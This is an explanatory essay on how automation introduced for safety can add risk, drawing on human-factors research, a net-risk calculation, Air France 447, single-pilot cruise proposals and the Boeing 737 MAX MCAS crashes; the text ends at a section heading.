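# When automation deployed for safety adds new risks of its own

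## How a safety system can add risk

Automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, braking a car or checking a prescription for a dangerous dose. Organisations automate to save money and time, and very often they cite safety too. The usual argument is that people get tired, misread instruments and forget steps, and that some of their mistakes kill. Machines make fewer such mistakes, the argument goes, so a machine that replaces or backs up a person will save lives. An argument for automation is safety-framed when it rests on preventing harm that human operators cause or suffer.

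Many arguments made on safety grounds have turned out to be correct, but those two premises are not enough to support the conclusion. A machine that avoids the old mistakes may fail in ways that no person would, and the people around it change what they do once it arrives. Whether a change made things safer overall depends on net risk, which compares the total harm to everyone affected before and after the change, including any harm it added.

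The argument revived strongly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators named operator errors among the causes. According to the retired accident investigator Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), managers, designers and regulators then called for removing human operators from such systems altogether to eliminate human error. Strauch lists several works that explained why this would make matters worse, including a short paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

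### Bainbridge's replies

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where control-room operators monitor continuous production. A designer may regard those operators as unreliable and want to remove them. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of problems once the plant is running. Automation in this sense moves human error from operation to design, where it may go unnoticed until particular conditions expose it. Bainbridge gave no figures for designers' errors. She wrote that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish it because staff report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began.

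The operator keeps whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and these may be an arbitrary collection. Typically the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from an automatic system, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process to a new level, as when a plant has to run hotter. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its target with few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators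 had learned in earlier, manual work, and that later generations would never acquire them.

Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what a process is doing before taking control of it. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly on an alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance show that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, since they can copy down readings without taking them in. A more basic problem is that if a computer runs the process because it weighs more factors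 than a person can, and faster, no person can check each decision as the computer makes it. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. In an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch cites, operators also detected system failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one.

Despite these problems, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do for failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She also cited a study in which control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot, although people did better by hand on a single simple control task. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift and practice in simulators,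 though she cautioned that simulator practice cannot cover faults nobody has thought of. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. Thirty-four years later, Strauch judged that the problems were still unresolved.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes the view that operators are mainly a source of error. Engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, but few of the usual safety measures would work without it. Written procedures, for instance, cannot cover every situation, so people have to fill the gaps. Accident reports record the mistakes people make, but the accidents they prevent usually go unreported. The share of accidents that involve human error is therefore a poor guide to how many accidents removing people would prevent.

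### Five routes to added harm

Bainbridge wrote about the operator. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener took a wider view in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), whose title borrows the medical term for harm caused by treatment. He distinguished the target risk, which a protective measure aims to reduce, from the countervailing risks that the measure increases. He still thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm. Safety systems produce countervailing risks in five main ways, and a single system can do so in several of these ways at once.

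The simplest way a safety system can add risk is by malfunctioning. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has confirmed that 28 people in the United States died when defective Takata airbag inflators exploded. Long exposure to heat and humidity makes these inflators prone to explode. This is a failure mode, or way of going wrong, that a car without airbags does not have.

A safety system can also make the people who check it worse at their job. A writer with a spelling checker, for example, may stop proofreading, so that errors the program misses go into print. This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too rarely, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. She may also accept a wrong word because the program proposed it, or take the lack of a red underline as proof that a sentence is correct. This is automation bias, which means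 relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. After some years she may no longer be able to spell the word unaided. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. Strauch sees Bainbridge's influence in later research on all three, including the experiments on complacency. A better machine does not necessarily reduce the problem. According to slides on a NASA training site, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, though making the automation's workings visible to its operators can reduce those problems.

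People may take more risk when a safety measure makes them feel, or be, better protected. This is called risk compensation, and in a lecture on injury prevention James Hedlund described it as the theory that people "use up" the additional safety. An everyday example is standing closer to somebody who wears a face mask, though *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found this compensation to be partial at best. In an experiment that the traffic researcher Leonard Evans describes in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), drivers at a junction had to decide whether to cross in front of an oncoming car, sometimes with their own car's acceleration restricted and sometimes not. Full acceleration gave them an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps.

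Evans concluded from fatality records, observations of drivers and a test-track study that drivers required by law to wear seat belts drove about as carefully as before, and possibly slightly more carefully. Researchers have disagreed since 1975 about how far drivers offset car safety rules in general by taking more risks. Peltzman (1975) reported signs of increased risk-taking in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, but Crandall and Graham (1984) found in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* that the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it.

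A safety measure can also cause risk transfer, which means lowering the danger to one group in a way that raises it for another. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple (1985) warned that safety regulation can have this result, while granting that most safety measures probably work without any conspicuous shift. Early passenger-side airbags, for example, had saved 164 lives by 1997 but killed 32 children, according to government figures that Wiener cites. Even an airbag that worked as designed could kill a child with the force that protected an adult, and the children had no say in the matter. Wiener pointed out that a weaker airbag would spare some children but fail to save some adults, and that a better design might protect both.

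The last way a safety system can add risk is by increasing exposure, which is how much of the risky activity takes place, such as kilometres driven or operations performed. An activity tends to grow when there is a safer or gentler way to do it. When surgeons can remove a gallbladder through small cuts, patients who would once have put up with their gallstones may choose the operation. Exposure does not always grow, however. In *Randomized controlled trial testing the impact of high-protection sunscreens on sun-exposure behavior*, adults with the stronger sunscreen sunbathed for 12.9 hours a week, compared with 14.6 hours for those with the weaker one, and fewer of them burned (14 percent against 24 percent).

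### Adding up the harm

All five effects fit into one line of arithmetic:

net change = E1 × [h × (1 − b) × (1 + c) + n] − E0 × h

Here h is the baseline harm rate before the new system, for instance deaths per billion kilometres. b is the share of that harm the system would remove if everybody behaved as before, c is the rise in the remaining harm because people change their behaviour, and n is the rate of new kinds of harm. E0 and E1 are the exposure before and after. One works out the formula separately for each affected group and then adds the results, so that a risk transfer shows as a fall for one group and a rise for another. A negative total means less harm overall.

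Malfunctions belong in n and risk compensation in c. Weaker monitoring and skill can raise both. An inattentive supervisor fails to catch more of the machine's own failures, which raises n, and an operator who is out of practice copes worse with the old dangers, which raises c. Anyone doing the calculation must count each death only once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new car safety system would prevent 30 percent of deaths if drivers behaved as before. But drivers relax, so the remaining harm rises by 20 percent, and the system's own failures kill 10 people per billion kilometres.

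| Step | Calculation | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | h | 100 |
| The system prevents 30% | 100 × 0.70 | 70 |
| Changed behaviour adds 20% | 70 × 1.20 | 84 |
| New kinds of failure add 10 | 84 + 10 | 94 |

The rate has fallen from 100 to 94 deaths per billion kilometres, but driving has become easier, and people now drive 10 percent more. If they drove one billion kilometres before, they now drive 1.1 billion, and deaths rise from 100 to 103.4 (1.1 × 94). A forecast based on b alone would have shown 30 fewer deaths than before.

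In this example, then, driving became safer per kilometre, but the number of deaths did not fall. The rate matters to someone deciding whether to make a particular journey. A government that wants fewer road deaths has to look at the total, which in the example rises if driving grows by more than about 6.4 percent. Neither number is enough to decide whether the change was worthwhile, because the additional kilometres also took people to places they wanted to reach. Some may have replaced motorcycle trips, in which case deaths among motorcyclists fell, but the calculation includes that only if it counts motorcyclists separately.

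The behaviour term has a precedent in Evans, who wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers expect if behaviour stays the same. When f is zero, people's reactions have no meaningful effect on safety. At −1 they cancel the whole benefit, and below −1 the measure does harm. In the invented example, before counting the new failures, behaviour reduces the expected improvement from 30 percent to 16 percent, so f is about −0.47. Behaviour alone would cancel the benefit if it raised the remaining harm by about 43 percent. Evans put f for compulsory seat belts between −0.1 and 0.2, which is close to no reaction.

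Evans placed marked pedestrian crossings below −1. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 marked crossings and 31 in 400 unmarked ones, a ratio of almost six to one. The comparison has to account for exposure, because more people used the marked crossings. Relative to the number of users, about twice as many were hit there. He suggested that the markings had given pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify.

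Gallbladder surgery is a real case in which the death rate per operation fell without a clear fall in total deaths. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (Steiner and colleagues, 1994) followed the arrival of keyhole surgery in all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals. Deaths per operation, open and keyhole combined, fell by a third, from 0.84 percent in 1989 to 0.56 percent in 1992. The number of operations per resident rose by 28 percent, and the total number of deaths did not change significantly. Together, the two changes imply roughly 15 percent fewer deaths per resident, so the figures are compatible with either a modest gain or none. Keyhole patients also tended to be younger and were less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder, so some of the drop in the overall death rate may reflect healthier patients. A count of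 deaths in surgery also leaves out the harm the additional patients would have suffered from untreated gallstones, which is the proper baseline for them.

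## Airline cockpits: pilots who monitor instead of fly

Early jet airliners carried two pilots, a flight engineer who looked after the engines and fuel, and on some long routes a navigator. They already had autopilots, but a basic autopilot does little more than hold a heading and an altitude. Manufacturers later added the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, and the flight-management computer, which spread through airline fleets in the 1980s. The flight-management computer stores the route, works out the aircraft's position, calculates when to climb and descend, and sends commands to the autopilot and autothrottle. Other computers took over most of the flight engineer's work, and new airliners came to need only two pilots. On a typical flight today, a pilot takes off by hand and switches on the autopilot within a few minutes. Both pilots then mostly monitor the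 flight until one of them switches the autopilot off, often only shortly before landing.

Designers had good reason to expect automation to reduce two kinds of accident that have caused a large share of airline deaths. In controlled flight into terrain, a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground without realising how close the ground is. A computer that tracks the aircraft's position and shows it on a map makes that mistake less likely. In loss of control, the aircraft leaves the range of speeds and angles in which it can fly normally. Airbus addressed this with flight-envelope protection, introduced on the A320 in 1988. Its computers do not carry out stick commands that would take the aircraft past set limits.

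An autopilot spares pilots hours of small corrections, which leaves them more attention for the weather, other traffic and the state of the aircraft. The argument that autopilots improve safety depends on pilots using some of that attention to check the automation.

### How often people catch the automation's failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people check automation. Forty people took part in two experiments, each working through four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first experiment, they simultaneously kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the right levels, and monitored a set of engine gauges. An automatic system normally detected and corrected abnormal gauge readings, but it sometimes failed, and the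 participant then had to notice the problem.

The automation caught 88 percent of the faults throughout for some participants and a little over half for others. For a third group, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the groups differed sharply. Participants whose automation stayed at one rate caught only 33 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose automation switched caught 82 percent.

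In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so the failures were easy to see. People missed them when they had other tasks to do and the automation's constant reliability gave them no reason to change how often they looked.

Even the better automation in this study failed several times in a session, which no airline would tolerate. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once. Among participants who also had other tasks, about half noticed the failure, and this group was more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

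The 33 percent detection rate describes only the person, though these results are usually cited as a warning about automation. Safety depends on how many faults get past both the person and the machine. If the automation misses 12 percent of the faults and the person catches a third of those, about 8 percent get past both. People who did all three tasks by hand missed about 30 percent.

| Who watches the gauges | Faults the automation misses | Share of those the person catches | Faults that nobody catches |
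|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | no automation | about 70% of all faults | about 30% |
| Person with steady 88% automation | 12% | 33% | about 8% |
| Person with steady automation that catches a little over half | nearly half | 33% | about 30% |
| Person with automation that alternates | about 30% | 82% | about 5% |

With the better automation, people became complacent and monitored much less well, but the person and the automation together still missed only about a quarter as many faults as a person alone. The poorer automation gave no benefit, because people stopped noticing about as many faults as it caught. On these figures, the automation has to catch about 55 percent of faults before the two together do better than a person alone.

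The alternating automation gave the best result, although it missed more than twice as many faults as the steady 88 percent version. Nobody would make an aircraft system unreliable on purpose, but there are other ways to keep people watching for faults. In another experiment from 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants ten minutes of manual control mid-session, and the participants caught more automation failures afterwards. This fits Bainbridge's advice to give operators some hands-on time in every shift.

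However, the calculation may overstate how well a person and the automation would perform together in an aircraft. The faults that the automation missed in the laboratory were no harder to spot than the ones it caught, but those it misses in flight are likely to be unusual, and pilots may also find them confusing. The simulation also counts every missed gauge reading equally, whereas one missed failure in the air can kill everybody on board.

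### The dispute over the word "complacency"

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, has long objected to explaining accidents by complacency. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel argued that the word only relabels the outcome. An investigator learns that a pilot missed a warning, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason the pilot missed it. Nothing in the record could disprove this explanation, and it doesn't explain what went on in the pilot's mind.

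Parasuraman and others reply that researchers can measure how often people check an automated system separately from whether they catch its failures. Metzger and Parasuraman did this in 2005 with air traffic controllers who had an automatic aid for spotting aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid failed, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who saw it. Eye-movement data can support or undermine the explanation that controllers miss conflicts because they check too little, since a controller might look often and still miss one.

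Part of the objection still stands despite this reply. Neville Moray, another psychologist, pointed out that somebody who divides attention sensibly among several tasks will look only occasionally at a machine that rarely fails, and will sometimes miss a failure. Calling that person complacent requires a standard for how often to look and evidence that the person looked less often. The 1993 detection rates provide neither. They show that steady automation draws attention away, but not that the participants were wrong to shift it. An accident investigator who knows only that a pilot missed something has even less basis for calling the pilot complacent.

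In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built their own model around attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones. How far it shifts depends on the workload, the machine's past reliability and the person's attitude to automation. This habit grows stronger while the automation works, as it usually does, and weakens when the person notices a failure. If the automation fails while the person's attention is elsewhere, they may overlook the problem. Similar lapses of attention contribute to automation bias when a machine gives advice.

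A review of earlier experiments found that experts as well as beginners became complacent, and that simple practice did not cure it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Better discipline therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem. A second pilot helps, but both pilots can trust the same wrong display.

### Air France 447

Participants in the experiments had trouble noticing that the automation had failed. The pilots of Air France flight 447 noticed at once but still crashed. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders, which searchers recovered from the Atlantic floor two years after the crash.

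According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the seats, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, small tubes on the nose whose pressure readings the computers use to calculate airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which has no stall protection.

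An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. At this point the A330 was flying level and was not close to a stall. The pilots could have kept it level by holding a suitable pitch and thrust, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required.

The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and while correcting the roll he also pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said they had lost the speed readings. The aircraft was now climbing, at one point at 7,000 feet per minute, and losing speed. The colleague told him to go back down. He lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

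After 46 seconds the stall warning sounded again and continued for 54 seconds. Neither man mentioned it. The co-pilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall with its nose still up. The captain came back roughly a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, when the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute.

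The airspeed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most. But the aircraft was soon moving forward so slowly that the computers treated the measurements behind the stall warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot did lower the nose, which was the right response, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. For a time, then, he could silence it by wrongly raising the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone on board died.

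AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's list of causes, which includes the blocked probes and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The investigators also found that the crew never identified the stall, and that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. They had to learn what was happening and take control in the same few seconds, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

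It is harder to say how much of this accident automation caused. Ice in pitot probes can also mislead the crew of a much simpler aircraft. In 1974 the three men flying an empty Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 in the United States trusted airspeed readings that ice had made too high. They raised the nose to slow down, stalled and crashed. In earlier cases of iced probes on A330s and similar aircraft, crews had kept control. In 2009 automation added a sudden handover in the dark to two people who had rarely flown by hand at that height, together with a stall warning that was misleading at very low speeds.

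### What pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) examined how far airline pilots in general have lost their skills, which a single crash cannot show. The researchers had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, and varied how much automation the pilots could use. They graded the flying and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about.

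Flying without the computers, the pilots still read the instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

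This matters for training because practising hand-flown approaches on a clear day mostly exercises the skills that had survived. Recognising a failed instrument is closer to what the crew of flight 447 had to do. However, the study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness came from deskilling and how much had always been there. The link with wandering thoughts could also run either way, because inattention may wear skills down or pilots with weaker skills may follow the flight less closely. There are similar uncertainties about skill loss among doctors who work with AI.

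### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airline accident rates fell as cockpits became more automated, which suggests that the benefits of automation outweighed the harm from complacency and deskilling. Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations. The first were the early jets, the second had more capable autopilots, the third introduced electronic displays and flight-management computers, and the fourth added flight-envelope protection.

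According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 percent lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation aircraft. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the preceding ten years. The gap is smaller for fatal accidents of all kinds. In *Airbus Report*, a summary of Airbus' figures up to 2013 by the consultancy Aerossurance, the fourth generation's rate is about half the third's.

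Air traffic has grown enormously, yet Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* shows both the number and the rate of accidents falling from decade to decade. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, airlines had 1.32 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025. Eight of the accidents were fatal and killed 394 people. None involved loss of control in flight.

Even setting aside Airbus's interest in selling fourth-generation aircraft, automation does not explain all of the improvement in safety. Newer jets also have better engines and structures. Over the same decades, airlines taught crews to challenge each other's mistakes, simulators improved, radar coverage spread, and investigators turned earlier crashes into new rules. Manufacturers and airlines fitted both old and new aircraft with ground-proximity warnings, which alert crews who are about to fly into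 terrain. Richer airlines in closely regulated countries tend to buy new aircraft first, while old ones often end up with poorer operators or carrying freight. Comparisons between generations are therefore also comparisons between different companies, routes and years.

The declines in particular kinds of accident are more informative than the overall rate. Deaths from loss of control fell most in aircraft with protection against it. Collisions with terrain fell sharply as navigation and warning systems improved, while runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway, had hardly declined by 2013. General improvements in airlines and training should have reduced all three. This pattern suggests that the technology caused a good part of the decline, although changes in training also targeted particular kinds of accident.

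Flight-envelope protection acts only when an aircraft nears a limit, whereas autopilot can fly it for hours, so good results for protection are weak evidence about the effects of long hours on autopilot. Protection can also fail, as it did on Air France 447, a fourth-generation aircraft that lost its stall protection along with its airspeed readings. A protective function can even cause a crash, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. But total harm from flying fell as automation spread, and there is no evidence in the record that airlines would be safer without it.

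### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Airlines now carry extra pilots on long flights so that crew members can rest in turn, and the proposal would reduce that need. The main attraction is a smaller crew, but the case depends on the claim that automation can safely make up for the missing pilot. A good record for two pilots with automation does not show that one pilot with more automation would do as well.

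European rules require two pilots at the controls of all jet airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started a rulemaking task to permit single-pilot cruising if it proved at least as safe as current practice, and commissioned research to find out whether it was. Fatal accidents are now so rare that no trial of reasonable size could answer this by counting them. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, instead examined what would change with one pilot in the cockpit in about two dozen situations, from an engine failure to a sick passenger. They used a pilot survey, earlier studies and two sets of simulator experiments.

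They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main concerns were pilot incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up.

When one of two pilots falls ill, the other usually notices. In an old simulation study with subtle symptoms, this took an average of a minute and a half. A lone pilot would need a machine to detect the problem, and Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every aspect of incapacitation. A computer could check for illogical inputs, but during cruise even a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, but they would find a problem later than a second pilot would, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

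Drowsiness is a more ordinary form of the same hazard. Automation that makes the work light enough for one pilot also makes it harder for that pilot to stay awake. In one of the simulator experiments, pilots were bored throughout the single-pilot period, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

Almost all the participants in the other experiment worried about losing cross-checking, in which each pilot checks what the other does. While the other pilot rested, one participant chose an unsuitable airport to divert to during a medical emergency in the cabin, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. Computers can check some predictable tasks, but with current technology they can't check every decision.

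The resting pilot is also a slow backup. Sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last 35 minutes. The draft procedure kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed period, but most participants found it hard to follow and several thought it unrealistic in an emergency. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask within the 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness a person has at that altitude.

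EASA also listed physical needs as an obstacle. The experiments assumed single-pilot periods of 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go to the toilet on average a little more than every two hours.

Some of the evidence was more favourable. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable under normal conditions. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just interrupted a single-pilot period, and the experiment showed no effect of sleep inertia on their performance. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not cover the most difficult minutes, before the resting pilot has woken and returned.

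Current rules already allow one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposal would lengthen the periods with only one alert pilot. This would increase exposure to the dangers of such periods, but not all of those dangers would be new.

The researchers showed that nobody had yet proved single-pilot cruising safe enough, but they did not show that it is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the planned support systems, so they could not judge how well those would work. Because EASA requires proof of safety before it relaxes the rule, the missing information counted against the change. If EASA instead required proof of danger to keep the rule, it might have allowed the change on the same evidence.

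Europe has moved no closer to single-pilot cruising in 2026. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported that EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking task as on hold, under a new title about "smart cockpits". The manufacturers have not dropped their proposals, and in December the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a pilots' campaign against them. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* presents the plan as cost-cutting that would harm passengers, though the federation's members also have jobs at stake.

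In May, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit throughout a flight, with a cabin crew member coming in whenever a pilot leaves. EASA first recommended this in 2015, after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountainside, but left the choice to airlines in 2016. The reinforced door that kept the captain out was a safety measure meant to stop hijackers.

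In February 2024, in one of the incidents behind the renewed advice, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa Airbus lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying steadily for about ten minutes, until the captain got back in and diverted to Madrid, but it could not have chosen an airport or landed there without a pilot's help. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop systems that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and to prove them on ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers single-pilot flights.

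## The Boeing 737 MAX: a protective function that acted on a false reading

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within the next two years, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high, and software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had added that software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the aircraft would handle acceptably when it was close to a stall.

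### Why Boeing added it

In 2011, with Airbus bringing out a more fuel-efficient A320, Boeing decided to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the new engines were too large to fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. As a result, the nose tended to rise further when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air.

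US certification rules require an airliner to handle smoothly as it approaches a stall. In one test manoeuvre, a steadily tightening turn, pilots found that the control column's resistance slackened as they pulled back. Increasing resistance warns the pilot that a stall is approaching, so a slackening column makes it easy to pull too far. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

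Accounts differ on whether MCAS was a safety system. The Ethiopian News Agency called it a safety feature designed to prevent stalls, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, wrote that it served to "change the column force feel". The panel's description is closer to the engineering. MCAS lowered the nose to make the MAX meet a handling rule, which protects passengers by helping pilots avoid stalls. Boeing told one airline that MCAS made the MAX handle much like the previous 737. The possible benefit of MCAS was small from the start, because airline crews hardly ever fly in the conditions for which Boeing designed it.

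### How it worked

A pilot raises or lowers the nose with the control column, which moves hinged surfaces on the tail called elevators. These are attached to the stabiliser, the horizontal tailplane, which also tilts as a whole. Pilots trim the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser with electric switches on the control wheel, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column.

MCAS moved the stabiliser too, but only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

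Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. These sensors are exposed and sometimes break. A press analysis that the House Committee cites found at least 140 cases on US aircraft since the early 1990s in which jetways, birds or other objects had damaged them.

The first version of MCAS was much weaker. It acted only at high speed, required both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, and could tilt the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots reported poor handling near stalls at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A slow stall involves no great g-force, and the delivered version required only a high angle-of-attack reading. Without the g-force condition, a single broken sensor could set off MCAS during an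 ordinary climb.

The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation separately. Nothing in MCAS limited the total, so repeated activations could tilt the stabiliser too far for the elevators to counteract. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column was too heavy to move after two activations with no response from the pilot.

### Three flights with the same fault

The Lion Air aircraft that crashed had shown speed and altitude faults for several days. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian transport safety committee, the replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the test after installation did not reveal the error.

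On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and did not stop. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, and once the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim the nose down. The crew trimmed it back up several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then disconnected the trim motor with two cutout switches. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he cut it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

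The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board, and the false reading was still present. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Within a minute the first officer had reported that the speeds and then the altitudes disagreed, had asked whether the captain wanted to turn back, and was talking to air traffic control. Just under two minutes after take-off, the flaps came fully up and MCAS trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which happened to disable MCAS. It stayed inactive for almost two minutes, until the crew retracted the flaps and made it possible for MCAS to activate again.

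Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots trimmed the nose back up after every activation, but did not fully undo the last few. They had started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds and never recognised that the stabiliser was the problem. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX, ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. Pilots were to turn off the trim motor with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Neither this order nor Boeing's bulletin from the day before mentioned MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, and the MAX remained in service.

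On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, and its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees. The stick shaker started and the instruments gave conflicting readings. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly reversed the trim. After MCAS activated a second time, he trimmed the nose up again, and the crew then used the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed.

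This stopped MCAS, but the same switches also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The stabiliser was still tilted too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. They could correct the trim only by turning a wheel by hand. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim movements, which suggests somebody had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died, and within days regulators around the world had grounded the MAX.

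### The analysis that passed it

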